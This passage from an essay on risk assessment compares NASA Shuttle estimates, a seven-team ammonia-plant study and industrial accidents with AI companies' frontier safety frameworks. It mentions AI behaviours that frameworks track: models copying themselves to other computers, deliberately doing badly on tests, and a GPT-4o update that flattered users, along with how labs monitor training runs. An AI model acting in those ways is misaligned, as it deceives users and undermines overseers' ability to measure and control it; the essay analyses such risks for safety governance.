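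Three accidents are a small sample, and two of them happened outside the United States, while the study was about American reactors. If the 1975 estimate had been right for every reactor in the world, there would still have been about a 4 percent chance of three or more meltdowns by 2012. The causes of the accidents are better evidence against the estimate than their number. At Three Mile Island, the control-room instruments did not let operators diagnose the problem, and at Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. The estimate was about right for the accidents the analysts had thought of.

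Calculations can also overstate risk. According to Jones, the early analysis that discouraged NASA from using the method gave Apollo less than a 5 percent chance of success. NASA landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space. Jones thinks that fear of those odds made the engineers more careful. If so, the estimate itself improved Apollo's chances.

### Leaving room for what the analysis misses

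Engineers routinely add reserves to estimates of cost, weight and schedule because projects can overrun them. The Shuttle programme, for example, cost 4.6 times its original estimate, adjusted for inflation. The US space, reactor and nuclear-weapon sectors have traditionally required no such reserve in safety calculations. In its 2014 report, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel warned that the actual risk of the agency's new rocket and capsule "could be significantly higher" than the calculated risk, and asked for a healthy margin.

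Imagine a spacecraft that must have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of losing its crew. If K is 5, the designers have to keep five times the known risk below that limit:

known risk ≤ (1/270) / 5 = 1/1,350

The margin therefore takes up four-fifths of the allowance. Without a margin, a design with a calculated risk of 1 in 300 would pass, although its real risk would be about 1 in 60.

K is hard to choose before the first flight. Benjamin and colleagues offer guidelines that link K to how an organization works. The guidelines list the extra risk, K − 1, which the following table converts to K.

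| K | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and risk has levelled off | four rocket programmes after 125 flights |
| about 2 | little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, inclusive management, familiar technology | Delta |
| about 3 | moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management, new technology | Atlas |
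| about 3 | significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and inclusive management | the Shuttle, if it had started with the post-Columbia improvements |
| about 5 | significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, fairly hierarchical management, new technology | the Shuttle as NASA ran it; reactors |
| up to 10 | extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, very hierarchical management, technology far beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz and Molniya |

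"New technology" here includes new combinations of old parts, tightly coupled systems, and designs scaled up beyond what their builders understand.

These numbers are rough. They rest mostly on four rocket programmes, and hurry, hierarchy and novelty tended to occur together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The Delta row doesn't match the Delta data, which gave a K of about 1. The most interesting comparison is between the two Shuttle rows. It suggests that better management and the later safety measures could have cut K from 5 to 3 on much the same machine, but it comes from modelling a scenario that never happened.

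One standard method for estimating human error gives some separate support for the direction of the time-pressure effect. In that method, a constant lack of time makes mistakes five times as likely, whether people are observing, interpreting, planning or acting. Benjamin and colleagues describe the guidelines as indications of typical size and recommend other estimates where better data exist.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

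A European project called ASSURANCE measured how far risk calculations can differ from each other, rather than from reality as in the Shuttle comparisons. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven experienced teams from companies, regulators and research institutes analysed the same ammonia plant between 1998 and 2001. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks.

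All seven teams found the most important hazards. Six then estimated how often each accident would happen, and their answers differed by up to four orders of magnitude. One team expected a certain ten-inch pipe to break once in 2,500 years, while another team expected it to break once in 50 million years.

Much of that disagreement came from confusion about the task. The teams had assumed different lengths for the pipe, from 10 to 900 metres, and one had assumed it was used for only 20 hours a year. When the organisers specified these details, the highest estimate for the pipe was only six times the lowest. For most accidents, the gap narrowed until the highest estimate was between ten and a few hundred times the lowest.

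The spread did not always shrink. For the rupture of a truck's tank, it grew from about 150-fold to about 3,000-fold. For a break in the arm that connects a truck to the plant, it was still 14,000-fold, because one team considered not only mechanical failure but also a truck moving by accident, a defective flange and a faulty connection. The team found no data for these additional causes and had to guess, and the guesses largely determined its result. Without that team, the spread would have been 40-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues call its estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and it was compared with the others. But a truck driving off while still connected is an ordinary kind of accident, and leaving it out because no database covers it treats its probability as zero.

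The teams also disagreed about the harm. They calculated how far from each accident the ammonia would stay concentrated enough to kill about 1 percent of the people exposed for half an hour. For a burst pressurised tank, the answers ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For ammonia spilling from a ship's tank onto water, they ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres, partly because experts disagreed about how much would evaporate.

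According to the organisers' summary, how teams defined an accident mattered more than any other factor. Some teams took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its entire contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one assumed that 40 percent of the roof failed. The teams also chose different databases, or different numbers from the same database. In an earlier European exercise on reliability, the error ranges teams gave for their results were much narrower than the differences between those results.

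The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong before an accident could happen, without using probabilities, and treated accidents with more barriers as less likely. Its ranking was nearly the opposite of the others. It put the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, because one or two failures would be enough, while all six other teams put it among the least likely. It put a break in the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, because there were four barriers, but four of the other teams ranked that accident first. The method ignored how often each barrier fails.

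The six teams that did use probabilities agreed fairly well about which accidents were most and least likely, despite their very different numbers. With an invented, very dense population around the plant, their estimates of deaths from a 1-in-100,000-year accident ranged from 20 to 2,000. All of these exceeded the Dutch limit of 10, so the teams agreed that the risk was too high.

ASSURANCE can't show which team was right, because there were no accidents to compare with the estimates. But if two estimates of the same frequency differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of 10 or more. The teams visited the plant only once and had limited access to its staff, so a normal assessment would probably have fewer misunderstandings. It would also have only one team, so there would be no second estimate to reveal a disagreement.

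### Better calculations

NASA's later work is the best evidence that risk analysis can improve. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others contributed to the 2009 Shuttle risk assessment, and outside experts reviewed its methods. It put the chance of losing a crew and vehicle at 1 in 85, with a range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 (Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*). By then NASA had lost two vehicles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65.

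That agreement is weaker than it looks, because the analysts already knew about both accidents and were not predicting them. The two numbers are also not directly comparable, since 1 in 85 was the risk of the improved vehicle in 2009 and 1 in 65 is an average over every version since 1981.

The stronger case for the later PRA is that it helped NASA decide what to fix. In the previous version, debris during launch was the largest risk, at 1 in 250. NASA reduced the loss of foam and added inspections, repairs in orbit and a way to rescue the crew, and by 2009 the estimated risk from launch debris had fallen to 1 in 840. The largest risk was then strikes by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris, at 1 in 277. Hamlin and colleagues also found that crew errors late in the landing made up about 7 percent of the total risk, which was an argument for keeping up pilot training.

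Managers came to rely on these results. According to a NASA presentation, *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, they used them in flight readiness reviews, in decisions during flights and in planning a mission to the Hubble Space Telescope. But Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, found that the Shuttle programme made better use of risk assessment only near its end.

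Both the Shuttle and the ammonia plant suggest that risk analysis is better at ranking dangers than at measuring them. But a ranking also depends on what the analysts know. In the retrospective, booster failure and debris strikes made up nearly three-quarters of the risk on the first flight. When Benjamin and colleagues removed what was learned from the accidents, those two hazards made up about 7 percent, so a manager using that ranking would have spent the money on other hazards.

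### Why AI companies can't just multiply by five

Benjamin and colleagues say the factors in their table of K values apply only when the known risk comes from a full-scope PRA and is consistent with experience of similar systems. They rule out using the factors with any method that "consciously neglects potentially important sources of risk." AI development seems to fit the lower rows of the table, because its builders scale up systems they don't fully understand and compete to release them, but that isn't enough to justify using the factors in those rows.

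No AI company has published a full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, and a factor-of-five correction can't be applied to an assessment that gives no number. If a company did publish an estimate for the dangers it listed, a factor of five might still be far too small, because it would also have to cover everything the company had deliberately left out.

Some AI companies already use one kind of margin by treating a model as over a capability threshold when tests can't rule that out. This allows for errors in measuring what a model can do, but not errors in the next step, when staff judge how likely the safeguards are to fail.

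Rocket risks fell as engineers gained experience, which gives AI developers some reason for hope. Chatbots are used far more than any rocket, and that use helps developers find and fix common faults. Experience helps much less with rare catastrophes, which leave few failures to learn from, and each new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. Benjamin and colleagues drop the margin only once a system, or an equivalent one, has run many times and its risk has levelled off. A company would struggle to claim that a new model meets this condition while selling it as much more capable than the last.

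ASSURANCE is easier to copy because it needs no accident data. A company could give several independent teams the same model, test results and list of safeguards, ask each for a probability and compare the answers. The first disagreements would probably be about definitions. For example, Google's threshold for cyberattacks depends on harm "at severe scale", and two teams could differ over what that means as much as the chemical engineers did over "catastrophic rupture".

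Assessors of AI companies could repeat the seventh team's mistake. The companies layer their safeguards, but Stelling and colleagues found that they set no measurable standard for those against misuse. An assessor without failure rates can still count the layers, but doing that led the seventh team to rank a truck's steel tank among the things most likely to burst.

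## What the assessment leaves out of scope

The scope of a risk assessment is the set of systems, hazards, users and stages of work that it covers. Anything outside the scope adds nothing to the calculated risk. In an invented example, a company lists three hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster this year, and leaves out a fourth whose chance is 1 in 100. The company calculates a risk of about 3 in 1,000 when the real risk is about 13 in 1,000, and it may then spend its whole safety budget on the three smaller hazards.

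No team can study everything, so staff at an AI company have to decide which models to assess, which hazards to list, whether to look at training and internal use as well as release, which attackers to plan for, and which changes should reopen an assessment. Each choice can be reasonable and still leave out a large risk, as the chemical industry and NASA both found.

### Chemicals that weren't on the list

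Process hazard analysis is thorough, but US workplace rules require it mainly at plants that hold enough of certain listed chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) picked the reactive chemicals on its list by their instability ratings, which describe how readily a substance explodes or breaks down by itself. A list lets plant managers and inspectors easily tell whether the rule applies.

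Many accidents start differently, when a worker mixes two fairly stable chemicals or a batch overheats. *Improving Reactive Hazard Management*, a 2002 study of such cases by the US Chemical Safety Board, found 167 serious incidents between January 1980 and June 2001, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's process safety rule nor the Environmental Protection Agency's equivalent covered. Only about a tenth involved chemicals with either of the two highest instability ratings.

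In over 90 percent of the incidents, published literature already described the hazard. Engineers could have found it by looking, but at many plants no process safety rule required them to.

The study shows that the list was a poor guide to where serious accidents happened. But the board's data were incomplete, and a count of accidents can't show that unlisted chemicals were more dangerous than listed ones unless we also know how many plants handled each. Covering more chemicals wouldn't have prevented every accident either, since many of the 167 involved chemicals the rules covered.

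An explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five workers in 1995, and unions then petitioned OSHA to cover reactive hazards. OSHA considered the idea for several years and dropped it from its agenda in 2001, citing limited resources and other priorities.

### New foam on an old tank

NASA's contractor made the insulating foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank with CFC-11, a Freon gas that damages the ozone layer. In the 1990s, it switched to a different gas for most of the tank. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the switch "unexpectedly" caused many more debris strikes on the orbiter and raised the calculated chance of losing the crew by about 80 percent. They attribute the switch to an OSHA directive, but it was the Environmental Protection Agency that phased out CFC-11, under the Clean Air Act.

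NASA reviewed and certified the new foam before flying it, but the review missed the foam's effect on debris, which became clear only in flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, unusual damage to the orbiter's heat tiles on a 1997 mission led NASA to begin nine flight tests of a remedy. The remedy didn't work, and after a flight in 2000 NASA closed the problem as an "accepted risk".

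If the foam change multiplied the risk by 1.8 and the repairs after Columbia cut it by 35 percent, the combined effect was 1.8 × 0.65 = 1.17. On those figures alone, the risk to the crew after the repairs was still about 17 percent higher than before the new foam.

The 80 percent comes from a model built years later. The piece that hit Columbia's wing came from a part of the tank where workers still sprayed the old formula by hand, so the new foam didn't destroy the shuttle. The case is still useful because NASA changed the foam to comply with an environmental rule, not to improve performance. A policy of reassessing the Shuttle only when it became more powerful would have missed the change.

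### Five frameworks compared

The table below compares five companies' frameworks. Most of the Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI entries come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and the remaining entries come from the companies' own documents.

| Framework | Hazards listed | Training and internal use | What reopens the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports | a report every three to six months; a significantly more capable public model; a significantly riskier internal one |
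| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework), April 2025 | biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | internal agents that substantially advance the capability frontier; any model at the "critical" level | a plausible chance of crossing a new threshold; a major change in how people can use the model |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research thresholds | a new version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
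| Meta, 2025 | cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Meta stops development if it can't reduce a critical risk | evaluations at set stages |
| xAI, 2025 | malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control | no conditions for halting development | no schedule for evaluations |

A longer list of hazards isn't necessarily better. xAI's framework includes loss of control, which Meta's omits, but unlike Meta's, it doesn't say when the company will test. A listed hazard with no test date may get less attention than an unlisted one that staff study informally.

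### "Not a frontier model"

A framework covers only the models that fit its definition, and the company usually decides which ones do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves unclear cases to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. Meta's framework applied to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, so a model could drop out of scope because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before.

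OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. The next day, OpenAI published its new framework. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, promised that the company would keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". In May, OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision on GPT-4.1 more fully, saying that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model.

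Google used a different label, "experimental", when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025. Within days it opened the model to all Gemini app users. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model for safety but had not published a model card (Google's version of a system card) because the release was experimental. Google published the card about three weeks after the launch.

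In both cases, the published assessment was missing, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had done a full assessment or a quick check. Neither case proves that a company skipped its tests.

OpenAI's explanation is the better of the two, because a weaker model is unlikely to bring a new dangerous ability if the company has already assessed a stronger one. The argument doesn't extend to behaviour, though, since a less capable model can still be less honest or easier to misuse. Once anyone can use the model, the label "experimental" is no indication of its risk.

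### Hazards that fail the entry test

OpenAI explains its choice of hazards in more detail than most. It fully tracks a hazard only if the hazard meets five conditions:

- There is a plausible way for the harm to happen.
- Tests can measure the abilities behind it.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It would be new, in the sense that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.
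- It would be immediate, or impossible to put right.

Most of these conditions select for bigger or more likely harms, but the second selects for harms that testers can test for. OSHA's list had a similar weakness because instability ratings were easier to look up than dangerous combinations of chemicals.

The severity condition also sets a much higher threshold than California's law. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times the state's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries and still fall below OpenAI's.

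OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate violations.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, of hazards it researches but doesn't routinely test for. The company's stated reasons were that the fissile material and specialised equipment needed to build a nuclear weapon are very hard to get, and that it can't fully study the risk by itself because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. Scarce materials and equipment make a disaster less likely, but OpenAI's limited ability to study the risk only makes the estimate more uncertain.

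The second list also includes several ways for a company to lose control of a model, such as the model copying itself to other computers or deliberately doing badly on tests. These hazards are partly in scope, because OpenAI says it may require a report on safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches a high level in any tracked category. However, its main table of required safeguards includes protection against a misaligned model only in the cyber category. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this, although it considered the new version much better on misalignment than the old one, which covered alignment in one sentence.

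OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the one that counts under California law, has a different list of risks, with manipulation back on it, along with loss of control and nuclear weapons. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three categories but not yet for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory." It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right for political influence campaigns, which are easier to spot in real use than in a test, but protection then depends entirely on the monitoring.

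Anthropic's list of hazards has changed too. METR found that the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyber operations. Of those four kinds of weapon, Anthropic now commits to covering only chemical and biological ones in every risk report, and cyberattacks have no threshold of their own. However, misaligned AI has become a separate hazard. Anthropic can add other hazards to a report, and it must publish its criteria for choosing them. It says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and handle wider legal duties in separate documents.

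Companies could look for hazards more systematically. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues for doing this. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it can access and act on, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from a few well-known scenarios. For each, they ask what could go wrong if the system were very good at something and if it were bad at it. They also trace harms backwards to whatever would make them possible. This is close to what a chemical team does with its prompts, and it makes it harder to leave out a danger just because it isn't well known. It would take more time than checking a list of three, and companies can choose not to do it because the law largely leaves the method open.

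### Before release

Many early safety commitments focused on release, which made sense when the main worry was misuse by the public. But a model that can write code and use tools can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it.

Anthropic's policy covers some of this period. Its risk reports must include any internal model that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this means any model that staff deploy for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses those greater risks. Because the 30 days start at that determination rather than when staff begin using the model, a slow determination delays the analysis. The next risk report must review whether the decision to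 use the model internally still looks reasonable.

OpenAI's governance framework is narrower. It covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework goes further and requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level or the company forecasts that it will.

That rule only works if the forecast comes in time. Staff find out how capable a model is partly by giving it tools and running it, which is the activity the safeguards are supposed to protect. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools only after deciding in August 2026 that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

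OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest. These were internal deployments of its best models and those models' main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools.

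After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI extended its monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives a company an understandable reason to start with the runs it considers most dangerous.

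OpenAI has since moved further from a release-centred approach. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These large changes in scope came after an incident had exposed the danger.

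### Choosing the attacker

Testers assume a particular kind of attacker when they test a model for misuse. OpenAI tries to get as much dangerous help from its models as "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could. If that adversary is a novice, testers have less reason to try everything an expert would. Model A, the invented system from earlier, solved 58 of 100 simulated break-ins with ordinary tools. A skilled team that retrained it might reach 80, and 58 would still be the correct score for attackers who have only ordinary tools.

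Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The higher one concerns well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic explicitly includes attackers backed by the most powerful states, and malicious employees with the highest levels of access, only at its threshold for automated research. It had left such employees out of one of its security standards in May 2025. Even at the automated research threshold, both groups appear in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

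States have strong reasons to steal a powerful model, and a company can reasonably say that it can't stop a determined intelligence agency. But the risk of theft is just as large when the security team can do little about it, so someone deciding whether to build the model needs to take it into account.

### Small updates

Companies frequently change released models. A full assessment after every change would take far too long, so frameworks have to specify which changes require one. Nearly all the triggers in the table concern increases in capability.

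Such a trigger needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose a company reassesses a model when its test score has risen by 10 points, and each update adds 4. Staff who compare each version with the one before will never reassess the model, however high its score climbs, but they will reassess it at the third update if they compare it with the last version they fully assessed. Anthropic uses this safer comparison for public models. It must publish an analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Its regular reports also limit how long gradual changes can go unexamined.

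OpenAI's framework covers small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is partly circular, since someone has to test an update to find out whether its capabilities have grown unexpectedly. OpenAI reduces the problem by using automated tests that it can repeat often. It also assumes that a version it makes from a model below its "high" threshold will usually need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a big jump in capability.

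OpenAI's framework also applies when the company releases a model's weights, lets customers retrain it or adds significant features, if the earlier reports no longer fit. Its governance framework has a similar rule for new integrations that increase risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These rules can catch a model that becomes more dangerous without becoming more capable.

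None of these triggers would clearly catch a change in a model's character. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the test scores and user ratings looked good, so OpenAI released it. The company withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that its release tests had not measured flattery. The update was not a catastrophe, but it resembles the Shuttle's foam in that the checks made beforehand didn't cover what went wrong.

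### Priority or omission

The case for a narrow scope is strong. Safety teams are small compared with the number of things that could go wrong, and an assessment of forty hazards may examine none of them properly. A company is right to put its best people on pandemics and leave spam to another team. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It also releases models more often than it used to, which leaves less time to assess each one.

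Readers can tell a priority from an omission by checking whether the company has stated the exclusion, justified it and set a time to revisit it. Stating it is the easiest part. Jackson and colleagues do so in a few lines, saying that their paper covers cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control, but not job losses or biased algorithms. Readers then know not to treat the paper as a survey of all AI risk.

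OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons does fairly well on this test. The company announced the change, gave reasons and promised periodic reviews, although one of its reasons was weak. The GPT-4.1 exemption does worse, because the public learned of it only when a journalist asked. OpenAI had a sensible justification for its partial monitoring, but it described the gap publicly only after an incident. OSHA's list was public and rested on a stated criterion, but the agency failed the third part of the test. It took the question off its agenda even though it had received a petition and knew of five deaths.

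An assessment can leave out a hazard because it is very unlikely or because another team handles it, provided that somebody checks the claim. A hazard that can't be measured yet can be left out of the tests, but not out of the final judgment. A company that excludes nuclear weapons from its testing can still note beside its overall risk estimate that they aren't included, so that the executive who approves the release knows the true figure is higher.

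## Assessing the parts separately and missing the whole

An assessment can cover every hazard on its list and still misjudge the overall risk, because staff usually study hazards, components and safeguards one at a time. They have good reasons to work this way. An expert on rocket engines can't judge a life-support system, and a biologist who can assess a model's advice on viruses usually can't assess its hacking ability. Dividing the work also makes somebody responsible for each piece. Three NASA centres, several main contractors and scores of subcontractors worked on the Space Shuttle, and no single team could have reviewed all of it in detail.

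When each team reports only on its own part and nobody assesses the whole system, the assessment can miss risks that don't belong to any one part. For example, if a single event can disable every backup, each backup's team may have done its job well and still not have looked for that event.

### Three illustrations

The errors can be surprisingly large. All the numbers in these illustrations are invented.

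Illustration 1: safeguards. A plant has three safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or 1 in a million. But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a power cut. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, so the chance of losing all three is

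0.001 + 0.009<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. Nine-tenths of the failures are still independent, but the risk is a thousand times higher. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the power cut would disable it too. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would halve the risk.

Illustration 2: hazards. A company studies five unrelated hazards and finds that each has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster this year. Its limit for any one hazard is 3 percent, so all five pass. The chance of at least one disaster is

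1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 percent. Dependence has a different effect here than it does with safeguards. If one event triggered all five hazards, the chance of any disaster would fall to 2 percent, but the company would then face all five disasters at once.

If a company releases eight models in a row, each 20 percent riskier than the one before, the last is 1.2<sup>8</sup> ≈ 4.3 times as risky as the model before the series. The company could truthfully report a modest increase with each release. If it had compared every model with the one before the series, it would have seen the risk double by the fourth release.

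### Hydrogen in the Shuttle's water

After the Challenger accident, the presidential commission recommended an outside audit of how NASA assessed the Shuttle's risks. A National Research Council committee spent 14 months on the audit and published its results in *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988).

NASA relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers took one part, listed the ways it could fail, and worked out the worst effect of each. If a failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, the part went on a list of critical items, and NASA could fly it only with a waiver. But the ground rules limited each analysis to a single subsystem. Contractors' staff did follow a failure into other subsystems, but they didn't ask what those subsystems would do next.

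One committee member checked what this meant for the hydrogen separator, which keeps hydrogen out of the Orbiter's drinking and cooling water. NASA's analysis listed two effects of a failed separator: an evaporator that helps cool the Orbiter would work less well, and the Orbiter could store less water. The committee member found that the evaporators might also shut down between 140,000 and 100,000 feet, which would affect the wider cooling system. He or she also found that the drinking water might no longer meet quality standards and that the crew would not know exactly how much water they had.

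NASA had a separate analysis for connections, but it covered only those between the Shuttle's major elements, such as the Orbiter and the fuel tank. The fuel cells, water system and cooling system were all inside the Orbiter, so that analysis didn't cover the connections among them, and the subsystem analysis covered only what was inside each subsystem. The committee apparently found no hazard analysis of hydrogen in the water either.

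The audit shows that the gap came from the rules of the analysis, so more careful work under the same rules wouldn't have closed it. It doesn't show how much risk NASA missed in this way, and hydrogen in the water didn't cause an accident. The rules also excluded software and human error as causes of failure, although a bad procedure can damage many parts. By the time of the Challenger accident, ground crews were regularly taking parts from one Shuttle to equip another. Neither the failure analysis nor the hazard analysis included this extra handling as a possible source of faults.

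The National Research Council found that astronauts and flight controllers had the broadest view of the whole vehicle at NASA, and that controllers in training had discovered real problems on spacecraft by tracing failures across elements. The contractor Rockwell had been auditing the Shuttle's electronics in a similar way since 1979, but these audits were too narrow and too few engineers had the skills to expand them. The council recommended a top-down analysis of the Shuttle as a single system, along with probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Ten years later, an unpublished Shuttle risk estimate still did not integrate its parts, and it was well below the full-scope estimates that followed.

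### A touchdown signal in mid-air

The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. To save money, NASA had not equipped it to send data during its descent, so investigators had to work out the cause from designs and tests. A board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, concluded in *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the engines had probably shut down too early.

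Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor meant to detect the ground and trigger engine shutdown, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and the movement could set off a brief false signal, which the software stored. The software began using the touchdown readings at a height of 40 metres, and the stored signal would have made it cut the engines at once.

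This could happen without any part breaking. In its review of the checks made before launch, JPL rated the tests of leg deployment and leg strength and a drop test of the lander as adequate, but rated the test of the touchdown sensing system, which joined legs, sensors and software, as inadequate. JPL also found that the sensor should have worked electrically, although its circuit had no filter against electrical noise. Engineers had never tested the touchdown software with the lander set up as it would fly.

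Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, nearly found the fault anyway when it ran a full-scale test of the landing legs before launch. But because of a design problem, the sensors were wired incorrectly and gave no signal. Spaceflight Now quoted Thomas Young, who led an independent review of NASA's Mars programme, as saying that the company corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the test. When engineers tested a similar lander in January 2000, the sensors tripped in four out of five attempts.

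NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) describes the false signals as known, but neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software would ignore them. People who understood the sensors had the information that the software's designers and testers needed. JPL's board thought that long hours and thin staffing, with only one engineer in many key technical areas, had led to a breakdown in communication between groups.

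JPL had no formal fault tree for the whole system before launch. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. JPL made one for the landing only after it lost the lander's sister craft, the Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. That loss also came from a mismatch between two teams, as Lockheed Martin had supplied navigation data in English units and JPL's navigators had expected metric ones.

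More than 50 senior experts worked on the new fault tree and the accompanying checks. The tree covered the whole system and included a premature touchdown signal. The experts stopped worrying about that signal because Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing reassured them. They accepted the description without testing it, and the software didn't behave as described.

The explanation is an inference. JPL's board had "little doubt" about it but, without flight data, couldn't rule out six other plausible failures, such as micrometeoroid damage to the heat shield.

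### One flood, four safeguards

Process hazard analysis can miss the same kind of problem because the team goes through a plant one section at a time. When the team considers "less cooling" in a cold store, it names a power cut as a cause and lists the backups. A flood isn't a change in the flow or temperature of any one pipe or vessel, so the team has to identify it some other way.

Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, made organic peroxides, chemicals that can decompose and catch fire if they get too warm. It kept some of them in warehouses as cold as −20 °F (−29 °C). According to the US Chemical Safety Board's accident report, *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), Arkema's hazard analysis listed four safeguards: duplicate refrigeration systems, emergency generators, liquid nitrogen for backup cooling, and refrigerated trailers.

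Hurricane Harvey flooded the plant in August 2017. By the night of 27 August, rising water had forced workers to switch off six of the seven cold warehouses and move the peroxides into trailers. At about two the next morning, the water reached the main transformers. The generators started automatically, but workers had to turn them off for their own safety. The flood also disabled the liquid nitrogen system, and then the forklifts and the trucks that moved the trailers. Workers carried the last containers by hand through water that was nearly chest-high in places.

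They loaded more than 350,000 pounds of peroxides into nine trailers but couldn't get three of those trailers to high ground. All three lost refrigeration and burned, the first on 31 August. Twenty-one people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes, and more than 200 residents had to stay away from their homes for a week.

A count of four safeguards can be misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the power fails once a year and each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. Multiplying these gives one fire in 100 million years. But if a flood that disables all four safeguards comes once in 500 years, the real risk is 200,000 times higher, and almost none of it comes from the equipment faults that each safeguard's owner would study.

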